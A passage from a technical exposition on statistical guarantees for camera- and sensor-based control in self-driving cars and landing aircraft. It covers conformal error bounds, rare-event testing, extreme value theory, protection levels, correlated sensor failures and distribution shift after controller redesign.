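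These results come from a probability model that Scarbro and colleagues built from the test images. The model draws a new set of states at every step, using only the aircraft's true state at that moment, so it leaves out errors that persist from one step to the next. It is also based on only about four misses, the number expected in 825 test images at 99.5% coverage.

Scarbro and colleagues also do not claim a safety guarantee with imperfect perception. They took the calibration images at random positions, but a shielded aircraft visits some positions much more often than others, so these images are not exchangeable with those it sees in operation. They propose recalibrating on data from the shielded system as future work. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a calibration designed to remain valid under such changes in the states visited.

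Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for perfect perception, provided the system starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. If the risk of each action is at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 10% and n = 30, this bound is 96%, so the guarantee allows failure in almost every run even when there are no perception errors.

### What a controller may conclude, and what it must do when the bound fails

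Suppose a bound of 20 centimetres has 99% coverage. Before the next image arrives, the probability that the error will exceed 20 centimetres is at most 1%, provided that the image is exchangeable with the calibration images. Once the image is known to show a tunnel, that limit no longer applies, and the probability could be anything up to 100%.

A guarantee for whole drives is more useful than one for single images because it combines directly with robust control. If the error stays below ε throughout at least 99% of drives, perception errors add at most Gε to the car's deviation in at least 99% of drives, where G is the error gain. A guarantee for single images does not support a similar conclusion about an hour of driving.

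In the remaining cases the error can be any size. With the nine calibration errors from the beginning and α = 20%, the bound is 11 centimetres whether the largest error is 40 centimetres or 4 metres. The timing of the misses is also unrestricted, so isolated misses and misses in pairs can have the same coverage. If the stripped-down car with K = 0.2 and a limit of 1.1 metres from the lane centre starts at the centre, one error of 4 metres moves it 0.8 metres sideways, and it then recovers if the following images are good. Two such errors in a row move it 1.44 metres, which is past the limit.

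The controller therefore needs protection that does not depend on the conformal bound. Limiting the innovation keeps a single miss from moving the estimate very far, but a longer run of misses requires a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person. Scarbro and colleagues' aircraft has a clear signal for when to use a fallback, because the controller can detect that no action is left. They suggest that it could then take another reading, stop or alert a human operator. Another reading helps only if its error is independent of the previous reading's error.

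An ordinary miss gives no such signal, because the output looks like any other. Detecting it requires a second sensor or a comparison with the predicted motion. A fallback is practical only if misses are rare. At 30 frames a second, isolated misses in 1% of frames would trigger it about every three seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second also needs about 3.6 seconds, or 107 frames, to stop within the braking limits of the Uber test car, and it still has to steer during that time.

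## Estimating very rare large errors

A bound with 99% coverage misses one image in a hundred, but vehicle safety requirements concern events thousands of times rarer. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the lane-keeping car's perception error exceeds 1.1 metres in at most one image in ten million. The most direct way is to test until the data support that figure.

### Testing without a failure

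If each of n independent trials fails with probability ε, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nε). This falls to 5% when nε reaches 3. After

n ≈ 3/ε

trials without a failure, the engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε. (The earlier figure of 299 calibration images for 99% coverage comes from the same calculation with ε = 0.01.) For ε = 10⁻⁷ the test takes 30 million trials. One failure during the test raises the number to 4.7/ε, and two raise it to 6.3/ε.

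Recording 30 million images at 40 images a second takes 208 hours of driving, which is enough only if errors in successive images are independent. If a large error typically lasts a second, the 40 images from that second count as one trial, and the test takes about 8,300 hours.

Tests that count collisions take longer still. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate from accident statistics that human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about once every 130,000 hours. An automated car would have to drive 3.9 million hours without a severe accident to show that it is ten times safer. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than ten years. Strictly speaking, every software change restarts the count, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

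Testing takes fewer trials if the tester can choose inputs on which failures are likely and then correct the estimate for that choice. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a sample-efficient way to estimate the error rates of language models. For rates between about 0.01% and 0.1%, the standard error was about 1% of the rate. Uniform sampling would need 10 to 100 million trials to be that precise. To do the same for road images, an engineer needs a simulator that produces difficult scenes on demand and must know how often those scenes occur in real traffic.

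### Why resampling does not reveal the maximum

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing n errors at random, with replacement, from the n recorded ones, computing the quantity of interest and repeating this many times. The spread of the results is a good measure of uncertainty for an average but not for a maximum, because no resample can contain an error larger than the largest recorded one, and about 63% of resamples contain that one. The bootstrap therefore makes the maximum look well established, even though the largest error in a second test of the same size has an even chance of exceeding it, as *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) shows.

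Dean and colleagues raise this objection to the bootstrap because their guarantee depends on worst-case constants such as the slope bound S. The bootstrap works for less extreme quantities. *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (2020) proves this for the three quantities in its title when the data are independent, and *MISS* (2018) recommends replacing the maximum with an extreme quantile. Estimating a quantile still requires data near it. With 10,000 errors, resampling can assess the level that 1% of errors exceed, but not the level that one in ten million exceeds.

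Dean and colleagues also remark that other measures, such as the conditional value at risk, need billions of samples to guarantee five nines of reliability (success in 99.999% of cases). They do not derive this number, which depends on the precision required. The conditional value at risk here is the average of the worst one in 100,000 errors. A billion independent images contain 10,000 of these worst errors. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the estimated average then has a standard error of about 0.7%. Ten million images contain only 100 of them, which raises the standard error to about 7%. With still heavier tails, the number of images needed rises steeply.

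### How much the assumed tail decides

An engineer can avoid collecting that much data by assuming a distribution and calculating the rare errors from it, but the result then depends mostly on the assumption. The three distributions below have the same variance, and the last two columns use a standard deviation of 10 centimetres.

| Distribution | Level that one error in ten million exceeds | In centimetres | Errors above 1.1 m, at 40 independent images a second |
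|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.3 standard deviations | 53 | practically never |
| Laplace | 11.4 standard deviations | 114 | every 39 hours |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | about 162 standard deviations | 1,620 | every 79 seconds |

Ten thousand independent errors are enough to tell these three distributions apart. The Student-t would produce about 32 errors beyond five standard deviations, the Laplace eight or nine, and the Gaussian almost certainly none. But the real distribution may be none of the three. Suppose that the errors are Gaussian, except that in one image in 100,000 the map detects the wrong line, 4 metres from the correct one. A sample of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no such error, in which case it looks Gaussian. A Gaussian fitted to that sample gives 53 centimetres as the error size exceeded in one image in ten million, when the true value is more than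 4 metres.

No statistical test can detect this fault in a sample that does not contain it. A sample of ten thousand errors with no failures provides direct evidence only about failure rates down to 3 in 10,000. Estimates between that rate and one in ten million come from the assumed distribution.

The tail of the error distribution also determines how a feedback loop fails. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies the probability that a sum of many independent variables exceeds a high level. With light tails, the sum becomes large because many terms are somewhat larger than usual, so moderate amounts of data give a reliable estimate. With heavy tails, a single huge term usually makes the sum large. If the data contain no term that large, the estimated probability is close to zero.

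The offset of the stripped-down car is such a sum, with recent errors weighted more heavily. With K = 0.2, a single error of 5.5 metres moves the car 1.1 metres. If the errors are independent and follow the Student-t distribution from the table, an error that large occurs about every 2.7 hours. The largest of 10,000 recorded errors would typically be about 1.8 metres. A simulation that draws from the recorded errors would need five errors of that size in a row to push the car out of its lane, so it would almost never show a failure.

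Huang and colleagues found in experiments with heavy tails that such estimates failed even when the number of samples approached the inverse of the target probability. The bootstrap vastly understated the uncertainty in these experiments.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory assumes a shape only for the tail. In its peaks-over-threshold method, the engineer chooses a high threshold u, keeps only the errors above it and models the excess, the amount by which each exceeds u. For most common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

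P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β has the same units as the error. The shape ξ determines how the tail continues. If ξ is positive, the tail falls like a power law with tail index 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 it falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative the errors have a finite maximum. If a share a of all errors exceeds the threshold, the level exceeded with probability q is

u + (β/ξ) × [(a/q)^ξ − 1], or u + β ln(a/q) when ξ = 0.

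Suppose 100 of 10,000 errors exceed 30 centimetres and the best fit is β = 10 centimetres and ξ = 0. The one-in-ten-million level is then 30 + 10 × ln(100,000) = 145 centimetres, or 1.45 metres. But with 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so −0.2 and 0.2 are both compatible with the data. With β adjusted to match, the level is 0.84 metres for ξ = −0.2 and 3.9 metres for ξ = 0.2, so the engineer cannot tell whether the map meets the limit of 1.1 metres. With a million errors and 10,000 excesses, the range would narrow to between 1.3 and 1.6 metres, and the map would clearly fail.

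Resampling can show this uncertainty, because ξ depends on all the excesses, not only the largest. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) drew 100,000 new samples from data on the number of victims in armed conflicts, and ξ was positive in every sample. This is good evidence of a heavy tail in the recorded range, but it doesn't show that the same formula holds for larger values.

In place of the missing data, the method assumes that moderately large errors and very large ones have the same causes. The map that detects the wrong line in one image in 100,000 violates this assumption, because its ordinary errors contain no information about the line 4 metres away. Even without such a fault, the generalised Pareto shape is only approximate at any finite threshold. Huang and colleagues found that the method helped somewhat but could add bias for this reason. They consider the estimated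 tail index more useful as a warning, because it identified cases where the uncertainty was likely to be understated and more data were needed.

### Overbounding

Satellite navigation engineers face the same shortage of data on rare errors, and they use overbounding. They replace the actual distribution with a Gaussian wide enough that errors beyond any given size are at least as likely under the Gaussian as in reality. In the earlier fog example, a Gaussian with the overall standard deviation of 6.6 centimetres gives a one-in-ten-million level of 35 centimetres, far below the actual 98. A Gaussian with the standard deviation for fog, 20 centimetres, overbounds the mixture and gives 107 centimetres, which is slightly too cautious.

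A Gaussian is convenient because a position fix is approximately a weighted sum of several measurements, and a sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. If the actual errors are independent and symmetric with a single peak at zero, overbounding each one also overbounds their sum. Biased or correlated errors need extra margins.

No Gaussian can overbound a Laplace or Student-t distribution at every error size, because the Gaussian's tail eventually falls faster. Engineers therefore require the overbound to hold only down to a stated probability. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the stated probability is one in ten million, the Gaussian needs a standard deviation of 21 centimetres to cover the Laplace and about 3 metres to cover the Student-t. Choosing between these figures requires knowing the tail of the actual error distribution, which the Gaussian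 was supposed to replace. Overbounding makes later calculations safe and simple, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed about individual errors.

### Protection levels for a runway approach

Aircraft receivers add a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to compute its position and usually receives signals from more, so it can check whether the measurements are consistent. It then computes a protection level, which is a bound on the position error. The probability that the error exceeds this bound without a warning is at most a stated, very small value. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the largest error that the operation can tolerate, the aircraft has to use another instrument.

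*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) was an early attempt to transfer this to cameras, using a drone dataset and conventional feature matching without a neural network. A Gaussian bound of three standard deviations should have held in 99.7% of frames. In one direction, with the default noise setting, it held in only 22% to 54%, depending on the flight. The paper's protection level held in about 85% to 95%. The worst flight apparently had errors in its map, which the consistency check cannot reliably detect because they can shift many features together.

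*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the check to a neural network that finds the four corners of a runway in an image. For each of the eight image coordinates, the network outputs an estimate and a standard deviation. A solver then looks for the aircraft position and orientation (six numbers) from which the real corners would appear closest to the estimated ones, giving more weight to coordinates with smaller standard deviations.

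Eight measurements and six unknowns leave two independent ways for the measurements to disagree. The system divides each remaining mismatch, or residual, by its predicted standard deviation, then squares and adds the results. If the errors are Gaussian with the predicted standard deviations, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 23 in only one image in 100,000. The system rejects images with a sum above the chosen limit. (The printed algorithm has this rule the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

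On 1,261 validation images, the average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The training objective may be partly responsible. As printed, it gives the logarithmic term twice its proper weight, which alone would make the standard deviations 29% too small. To test the check, Valentin and colleagues shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, imitating a mistake the network had made. The sums for these altered cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases.

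The argument for the Gaussian model is based on the central limit theorem, since image noise, lighting and other small effects add up. The theorem plausibly applies to errors of about a pixel, but not to the single large error a network makes when it mistakes another marking for the end of the runway. Good calibration on 1,261 images doesn't rule out such errors, because a test of that size with no failures can only show that the failure rate is below about 0.24%.

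The check fails completely if all the errors are consistent with a different aircraft position, because the solver then finds that position and the residuals are small. Valentin and colleagues point out that the check performs worse as the errors of the corners become more correlated.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, add the missing bound. For each coordinate of the aircraft's position and orientation, the protection level is

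gλ + kσ.

The first term covers a fault at one keypoint, a runway point that the network locates. The slope g is the largest coordinate error that such a fault can cause per unit of residual, and λ is the residual size at which the check would still miss the fault with a permitted probability. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the coordinate and k is a Gaussian quantile. For a total risk of 10⁻⁵, split equally between noise and faults, and a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per keypoint, k is about 4.6 and λ is about 7.

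They tested this in simulation with independent Gaussian noise of one pixel. The table gives the protection level for the distance along the runway axis.

| Distance to the runway | Keypoints | Estimated quantities | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | position and orientation | over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | position only | below 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | position and orientation | over 400 m |
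| 1 km | 20 | position and orientation | about 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | position and orientation | below 26 m |

Four corners are too few for estimating distance, because moving the aircraft forwards changes the image in almost the same way as pitching it slightly. Taking the orientation from another instrument helps a great deal, and so does using more keypoints. But the simulated noise is independent between keypoints. If real errors share a cause, such as glare or a slightly misplaced crop, additional keypoints will help less than they do in the table. The protection level is proportional to the assumed pixel noise, so underestimating the standard deviations by 20% makes it 20% too small.

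Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the fault probability of 10⁻⁴. Satellite operators have historical fault records, but no such records exist for neural-network keypoints. Confirming the rate would take 30,000 independent keypoint predictions without a fault, but the earlier validation set contains only 5,044.

With four corners, the method can cover only one fault at a time. If faults are independent, the probability of two or more occurring together is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible next to the total allowed risk of 10⁻⁵. But the 184-metre mistake moved the far end of the runway, which has two corners, and this suggests that corner faults can occur together. A correlation between them of 0.02 to 0.1, depending on how many fail together, would raise the probability of multiple faults to the total allowed risk.

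### Two channels and a common cause

The same arithmetic applies to redundant sensors. If two channels each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, they fail together with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0, the probability that both sensors fail together is 10⁻⁸. With a correlation of only 0.01, it rises to about 10⁻⁶. Such a correlation can arise from shared conditions such as weather, even if the failures are independent in any given weather. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner fail only in dense fog, which accounts for 1% of driving, and each independently fails in 1% of those cases. Each then fails once in 10,000 cases overall, and both fail together once in a million.

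*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes reducing the test data needed by combining several sensing systems and testing each separately. Its target is at most one fatal accident per billion hours, which would take on the order of a billion hours of driving to test directly. With three systems and a majority vote, perception fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the failures are independent, this happens with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 trials per system, while testing the combined system directly would take billions.

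They do not need perfect independence. The probability that both members of a pair fail together may be up to c times the product of their individual failure probabilities, and with c = 3 the total is still just below 10⁻⁹. They consider this plausible because different sensors tend to fail for different reasons. For example, bad weather affects cameras, while metal objects can cause radar errors.

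But the separate tests do not confirm that c is small. If two systems failed together once in a million trials, c would be 10,000, yet there would be a 74% chance of seeing no joint failure in 300,000 joint trials. Measuring c directly would take about as much data as the method saves. An engineer can look for shared causes in the sensors, their training data and their common software, but the resulting engineering argument has no confidence level.

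### From perception errors to collisions

Most perception errors do no harm, so the permitted error rate can be higher than the permitted collision rate. Oboril and colleagues express this as

collision rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation,

summed over speed ranges and kinds of error. From drone recordings of German motorways, they estimate that a car is in a situation where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a collision about 20% of the time. For one severe collision in a million hours, the perception system may therefore make up to five severe misses in a million hours. A zero-failure test of the perception system would take 600,000 hours instead of the 3 million needed to test for collisions. That is a useful saving, but still only a factor of five.

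Oboril and colleagues demonstrate the model with a single laser-scanner detector and 1.4 hours of recorded data. The detector made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate error gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second") and a severe collision about every 25 minutes. If each miss counts as one error instead, the estimate is a severe collision about every 2.3 hours. They plan to include the duration of errors in later work, and stress that a production system with several sensors should do much better than this academic detector.

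The multiplication is valid only if misses are no more frequent in dangerous situations than in others. Heavy spray can hide the vehicle ahead and also make its driver brake. If misses were three times as frequent in dangerous situations as on average, the collision rate would triple.

### Two cars and one towed truck

In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car struck a pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it extended across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software in February 2024. Waymo said the cars had incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move because its orientation did not match the tow truck's.

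The fault was in motion prediction, so the case is not evidence about the cars' sensors. Even independent sensors would not have helped if they all fed the same faulty prediction software. If such collisions were independent and happened to each car once in a million hours, two within minutes would be extremely unlikely. They are much less surprising when both cars run the same software and meet the same unusual object.

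Fleet statistics have the same weakness. A thousand identical cars collect test hours a thousand times as fast as one, but if none of them meets a pickup towed at an angle, their combined hours contain no evidence about that situation. Because the cars shared software, one update corrected the prediction in all of them.

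## How the controller changes the errors it meets

Updating the controller can also invalidate earlier tests. Engineers compute an error bound from images that the car took under one controller, then design a new controller around that bound. The new controller takes the car to different positions, where the perception map may make different errors. The redesign thus causes a distribution shift, meaning that the data the car meets in operation differ from the data used to compute the bound. Engineers can compute a new bound from data collected under the new controller, but they then have to design yet another controller around it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) compares this to a chicken-and-egg problem.

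### From 1% to 10%

Suppose the perception error almost never exceeds 20 centimetres while the car is within half a metre of the lane centre, but exceeds it in half of the images taken from further out. The old controller spends 2% of its time further out, so the error exceeds 20 centimetres in 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the images taken while it drives. For this controller, 20 centimetres is therefore a bound with 99% coverage.

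A wheel reaches the line when the car is 1.1 metres off centre, so an engineer who trusts the bound may let the car go 0.9 metres off centre. Under this limit, the new controller cuts bends, and the car spends 20% of its time in the outer strip. The error exceeds the bound in half of the images taken there, so it now exceeds the bound in 0.20 × 0.5 = 10% of all images, although the perception map is the same.

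More data from the old controller would only confirm the 1%. Separate bounds for the centre and the strip would still hold under the new controller, but only if it visits the same positions within the strip as the old one did.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a case in which the coverage falls to zero. They study errors in a learned model of a system's motion, not perception errors, but the circularity is the same. A single state x has to stay above zero. The model predicts that a positive input raises x, but it actually lowers x. The calibration runs use a constant input of −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. With their example values, the 90% bound on the model error is 1.34. A controller designed to withstand errors of that size applies a positive input to keep x away from zero.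 The model error is then about twice the bound from the start, and x falls and crosses zero within a second in every run. The reversed sign can be detected in the calibration runs, since x rises under a negative input, but the bound keeps only the size of the model error.

### When the runway leaves the image

Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) saw a similar effect with a camera in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*. Their system lands a light aircraft in a flight simulator, using vision for the last 800 metres of the approach. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and a matching program compares that part of the image with stored images to locate the runway's corners. The system then computes the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners. All the stored images come from the ideal approach path.

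On an ordinary landing, the estimated lateral position was wrong by 0.28 metres on average and the heading by 0.04 degrees. To test how much error the controller could tolerate, Shoouri and colleagues gave it the true state and used a search program to add errors to one quantity at a time. The landing stayed within its limits for lateral errors of up to 6.5 metres and heading errors of up to 2.5 degrees. The program tried only five samples for each error limit, so the real tolerance may be smaller, but the estimates still seemed more than twenty times as accurate as the controller needed.

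They then started the aircraft off the ideal path, on a grid of 441 combinations of lateral and vertical deviations.

| Source of the position | Acceptable lateral deviation | Acceptable vertical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| true state | −6 to 7 m | −9 to 8 m |
| camera | −4 to 6 m | −7 to 6 m |

The camera reduced the acceptable area by about 40%, far more than an average error of 28 centimetres would suggest. In some of the failed landings, the vision system stopped giving reasonable output, usually after the aircraft had begun to oscillate severely and the runway had disappeared from the image. This probably happens because the aircraft rolls and turns to correct a deviation, which turns the camera too. The views then differ from the stored images, so the estimates get worse and the next correction swings the camera further. The small errors on the ordinary landing were measured accurately,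 but only on the images that a good landing produces.

### One run as one sample

Treating each drive as one data point, as described earlier, avoids the problem of dependence between frames. The method applies to any closed-loop runs that use the same controller and whose starting conditions are drawn independently from the same distribution. It uses the largest error in each run to compute a bound that holds throughout the next run with a stated probability.

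If the controller keeps the car safe for all errors up to this bound, the whole run is safe with the same probability. But Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the engineer has to choose the controller before the runs and learns only from them which bound it must withstand. If the engineer then redesigns the controller for that bound, the runs change and the 99% no longer applies to them.

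An engineer can avoid the redesign by guessing the error limit in advance. Suppose she designs the controller for errors of up to 30 centimetres and then runs it 299 times. If no error exceeds 30 centimetres, she can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of future runs will stay within that limit. If any error does, she has to change the design and start again with new runs. More attempts make it more likely that a design passes by luck, so to allow for five attempts at the same overall confidence, she needs 459 runs for each attempt.

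### Testing the loop without describing the errors

If the runs are valid for only one controller, the engineer could instead count how many of them end safely. After 299 safe runs, she can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of future runs will be safe. This takes as many runs as testing the error bound, but it doesn't require labelled images, an error gain or an assumption about the worst sequence of errors.

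The direct count can also give a far stronger result than the error bound. In the earlier experiment by Yang, Pappas and colleagues, a small simulated car was safe in 93 of 100 runs, while the guarantee based on its error bound had fallen below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. If the 100 starting positions are representative of those in operation, the count alone shows with 95% confidence that at least 87% of runs are safe. The landing study by Shoouri and colleagues also tested the whole loop, but it used a grid of deviations rather than a sample of real approaches, so its share of failed landings does not estimate how often real landings would fail.

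An error bound is still useful because it shows how close the safe runs came to failure. If the controller tolerates errors of up to 30 centimetres, 299 runs with errors below 10 centimetres are more reassuring than 299 runs with errors of up to 29 centimetres. If the engineer can limit how much a change to the controller affects the errors, they can also sometimes adjust the bound for the new controller, which they can't do with a count of safe runs.

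### Recalibrating after every redesign

The simplest response to the shift is to repeat the cycle of running, recalibrating and redesigning until the bound stops changing. Suppose a more cautious controller stays closer to the lane centre and meets smaller errors, so that a controller designed for a bound of r centimetres needs a bound of 60 − 0.5r. Starting from 20 centimetres, the bounds are 50, 35, 42.5 and so on, settling at 40. If the controller reacts more strongly to r and needs a bound of 88 − 1.2r, the bounds are 64, 11, 75 and so on, and never settle, although 40 centimetres is again the right value.

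*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applies this cycle to robots that predict each other's movements. It scores each run by its largest prediction error, and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods in simulations with two and three agents. It also proves that the cycle converges if the sensitivity of the runs to the bound, multiplied by the sensitivity of the bound to the runs, is below 1.

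The second sensitivity can be much larger than 1 for rare errors, although they argue that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions. They measure a change in the runs by the average distance that outcomes have to move (the Wasserstein distance). Suppose the largest error is 20 centimetres in every run, and a redesign raises it to 120 centimetres in 1.1% of runs. The average change is 1.1 centimetres, but the 99% bound rises by a metre, so the sensitivity is about 90, and a theorem with that value would hardly ever apply.

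Even when the cycle converges, the controllers along the way have no coverage guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes convergence of the cycle from coverage after each update.

### Widening the bound to allow for the change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guarantee every step by limiting the change in each run instead of the average change. They compare two runs from the same starting state under the old and new controllers, and assume that the largest error differs by at most κ times the difference between the two bounds. If the old controller was designed for r(old) and its runs gave a bound of q, the new bound r has to satisfy

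r ≥ q + κ × |r − r(old)|.

With r(old) = 20 centimetres, q = 26 centimetres and κ = 0.25, the smallest solution is 28 centimetres, because 26 + 0.25 × 8 = 28. With κ = 0.8 it is 50 centimetres, and there is no solution when κ is 1 or more. Their proof that the bounds stay near a fixed value over many updates requires κ to be below 1/3.

These conditions are hard to meet over a long run. The general formula gives a κ that grows exponentially with the length of the run, though an engineer can also estimate κ from data. The conditions are even harder to meet if the perception map can switch to a neighbouring lane line, because a tiny change in the car's path can determine whether it switches. The largest error then jumps by 4 metres, and no κ below 1/3 describes the jump.

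For 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the method's printed formula also requires about 15,000 runs after every redesign. Most of these runs are needed only because the formula uses a convenient but loose inequality. An exact calculation would require 299.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) limits the shift by region instead. It calibrates a separate bound in each region of the state space, then widens it according to the region's diameter and a limit on how fast the error can change. For example, if the error changes by at most 20 centimetres per metre, the errors at any two positions in a region half a metre across differ by at most 10 centimetres. With this allowance added, the bound also covers a controller that steers towards the part of the region where the errors are largest. Maps that switch lines, discussed earlier,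 break the assumption that the error changes at a limited rate.

Dixit and colleagues claim joint assurances for perception and planning that hold in new environments and when the planner's settings change. Binny and Dixit note that 2025 work by Mei and colleagues, which also addresses shifts caused by the closed loop, guarantees safety only in static surroundings, without other moving agents.

### Collecting data where the next controller needs them

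All these methods find the difficult states only when a controller visits them. Sun and colleagues look for those states in advance. After training a controller, their algorithm finds the states where its Gaussian process is still too uncertain for safe control. It then samples the perception map near those states and repeats the process, up to six times. Far from the edge of the safe region, a rough estimate of the state is enough, so the algorithm takes few samples there.

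Adaptive sampling was compared with sampling the whole state space evenly in three simulations. In one, a cart balanced a pole, and the errors in the two measured speeds varied like a sine and a cosine of the state. A controller that treated these measurements as exact left the safe region in 85% of runs. Both sampling methods led to safe controllers, but adaptive sampling led to fewer unsafe runs for the same number of samples.

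The algorithm has to be able to put the system in any state it chooses, which usually requires a simulator. Conformal prediction could not use these samples directly, because the algorithm chooses them based on earlier results, so they are not exchangeable with new images. The confidence depends instead on the Gaussian process being a good model of the errors. Training also checks the safety condition only at 10,000 sampled outputs of the perception map, with 32 possible true states for each.

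### A bound that follows the errors

Adaptive conformal methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the bound during operation. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) feeds such a changing bound to a robot's controller, so that the robot can act differently when uncertainty rises. In a simple version, the bound rises by η(1 − α) after every miss and falls by ηα after every other image, where η is a step size. Adding up these changes over T images gives

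share of misses = α + (final bound − first bound)/(ηT).

As long as the bound stays limited, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the share of misses approaches α for any sequence of errors and any controller.

This does not limit when the misses happen. With α = 1% and η = 10 centimetres, a miss raises the bound by 9.9 centimetres and every other image lowers it by 0.1. Suppose the bound is 20 centimetres when the map begins to make a constant error of 1.2 metres. The bound is then too small for 11 images in a row, about a quarter of a second, while the stripped-down car with K = 0.2 moves from the lane centre to 1.10 metres, right at its limit. If the map then recovers, the bound takes 27 seconds to return to 20 centimetres. The share of misses over the whole period is exactly 1%, as guaranteed, but they all happened while the car was moving towards its limit and needed the bound.

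The method needs the true errors during operation. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that it also generally gives no probability that a run will be safe.

### Margins that grow with the network's uncertainty

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, need no true errors during operation. Their method extends the barrier functions that tighten the safety condition by a fixed error bound. In place of the fixed bound, it uses

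margin = φ × uncertainty of the network for this input,

where φ is the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty in the calibration data. An unfamiliar image should raise the uncertainty and make the controller more cautious, whatever brought the robot there.

They tried two measures of uncertainty. The first is how much the outputs of five networks disagree when each is trained from a different random starting point. The second, SCOD, uses a single trained network and compares how sensitive its output is to its weights on a new input with how sensitive it is on the training data.

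In the first experiment, a simulated one-tenth-scale car had to pass an obstacle using a laser scanner. The perception network had been trained on circular obstacles with a radius of at most half a metre. The test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres, in 1,000 runs for each method.

| | Ordinary barrier function | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
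| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| True distance within the margin | – | 20.6% of time steps | 70.3% |
| True direction within the margin | – | 54.4% | 99.99% |

In the second experiment, the network of a simulated four-legged robot with a camera was trained on spheres in clear scenes, and the robot then encountered a cube in a scene as pale as dense fog. It collided in 97 of 100 trials with the ordinary barrier function and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF. With 100 trials, a true collision rate of up to 3% would still be compatible with seeing no collisions.

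The collision figures are impressive, but the theory requires the true distance to lie within the margin, and with SCOD it lay outside in 79% of time steps. The car probably stayed safe because other parts of the method are conservative: the safety condition multiplies the margin by worst-case constants and treats each obstacle as the smallest circle that encloses it. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage was not their goal, and they claim only empirical assurance.

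Part of the problem is how Yun and Azizan calculate φ. A few calibration inputs with very low uncertainty but a substantial error make the ratio of error to uncertainty large. They therefore discard inputs with unusual uncertainty, which removed 5,924 of the 40,000 laser scans for SCOD. But the discarded inputs include those on which the network was wrong while its uncertainty was low. When they kept all the scans, φ for the distance more than doubled and the car got stuck in 71.7% of runs, yet the true distance still lay outside the margin in 43% of time steps.

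### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The runtime correction by Miao and colleagues changes the controller's input instead of its safety condition. It picks the riskiest state from the learned set of possible true states, such as the one that puts the car closest to the vehicle ahead, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. Despite this caution, the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

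The proof assumes that an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. This is reasonable for braking behind another vehicle, but it fails for steering within a lane, because steering away from the left edge is the wrong action for a car that is actually near the right edge. The correction can therefore make the car less safe when the set includes positions near both edges.

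Miao and colleagues collected the data for their sets during three hours of driving with a safe controller, then tested the sets with three other controllers. Sorting the results by steering controller shows how much the outcome depended on which one was used.

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Of these, safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| pure pursuit (steers towards a point ahead) | 15 | 6 |
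| Stanley (uses heading and distance from the path) | 15 | 12 |
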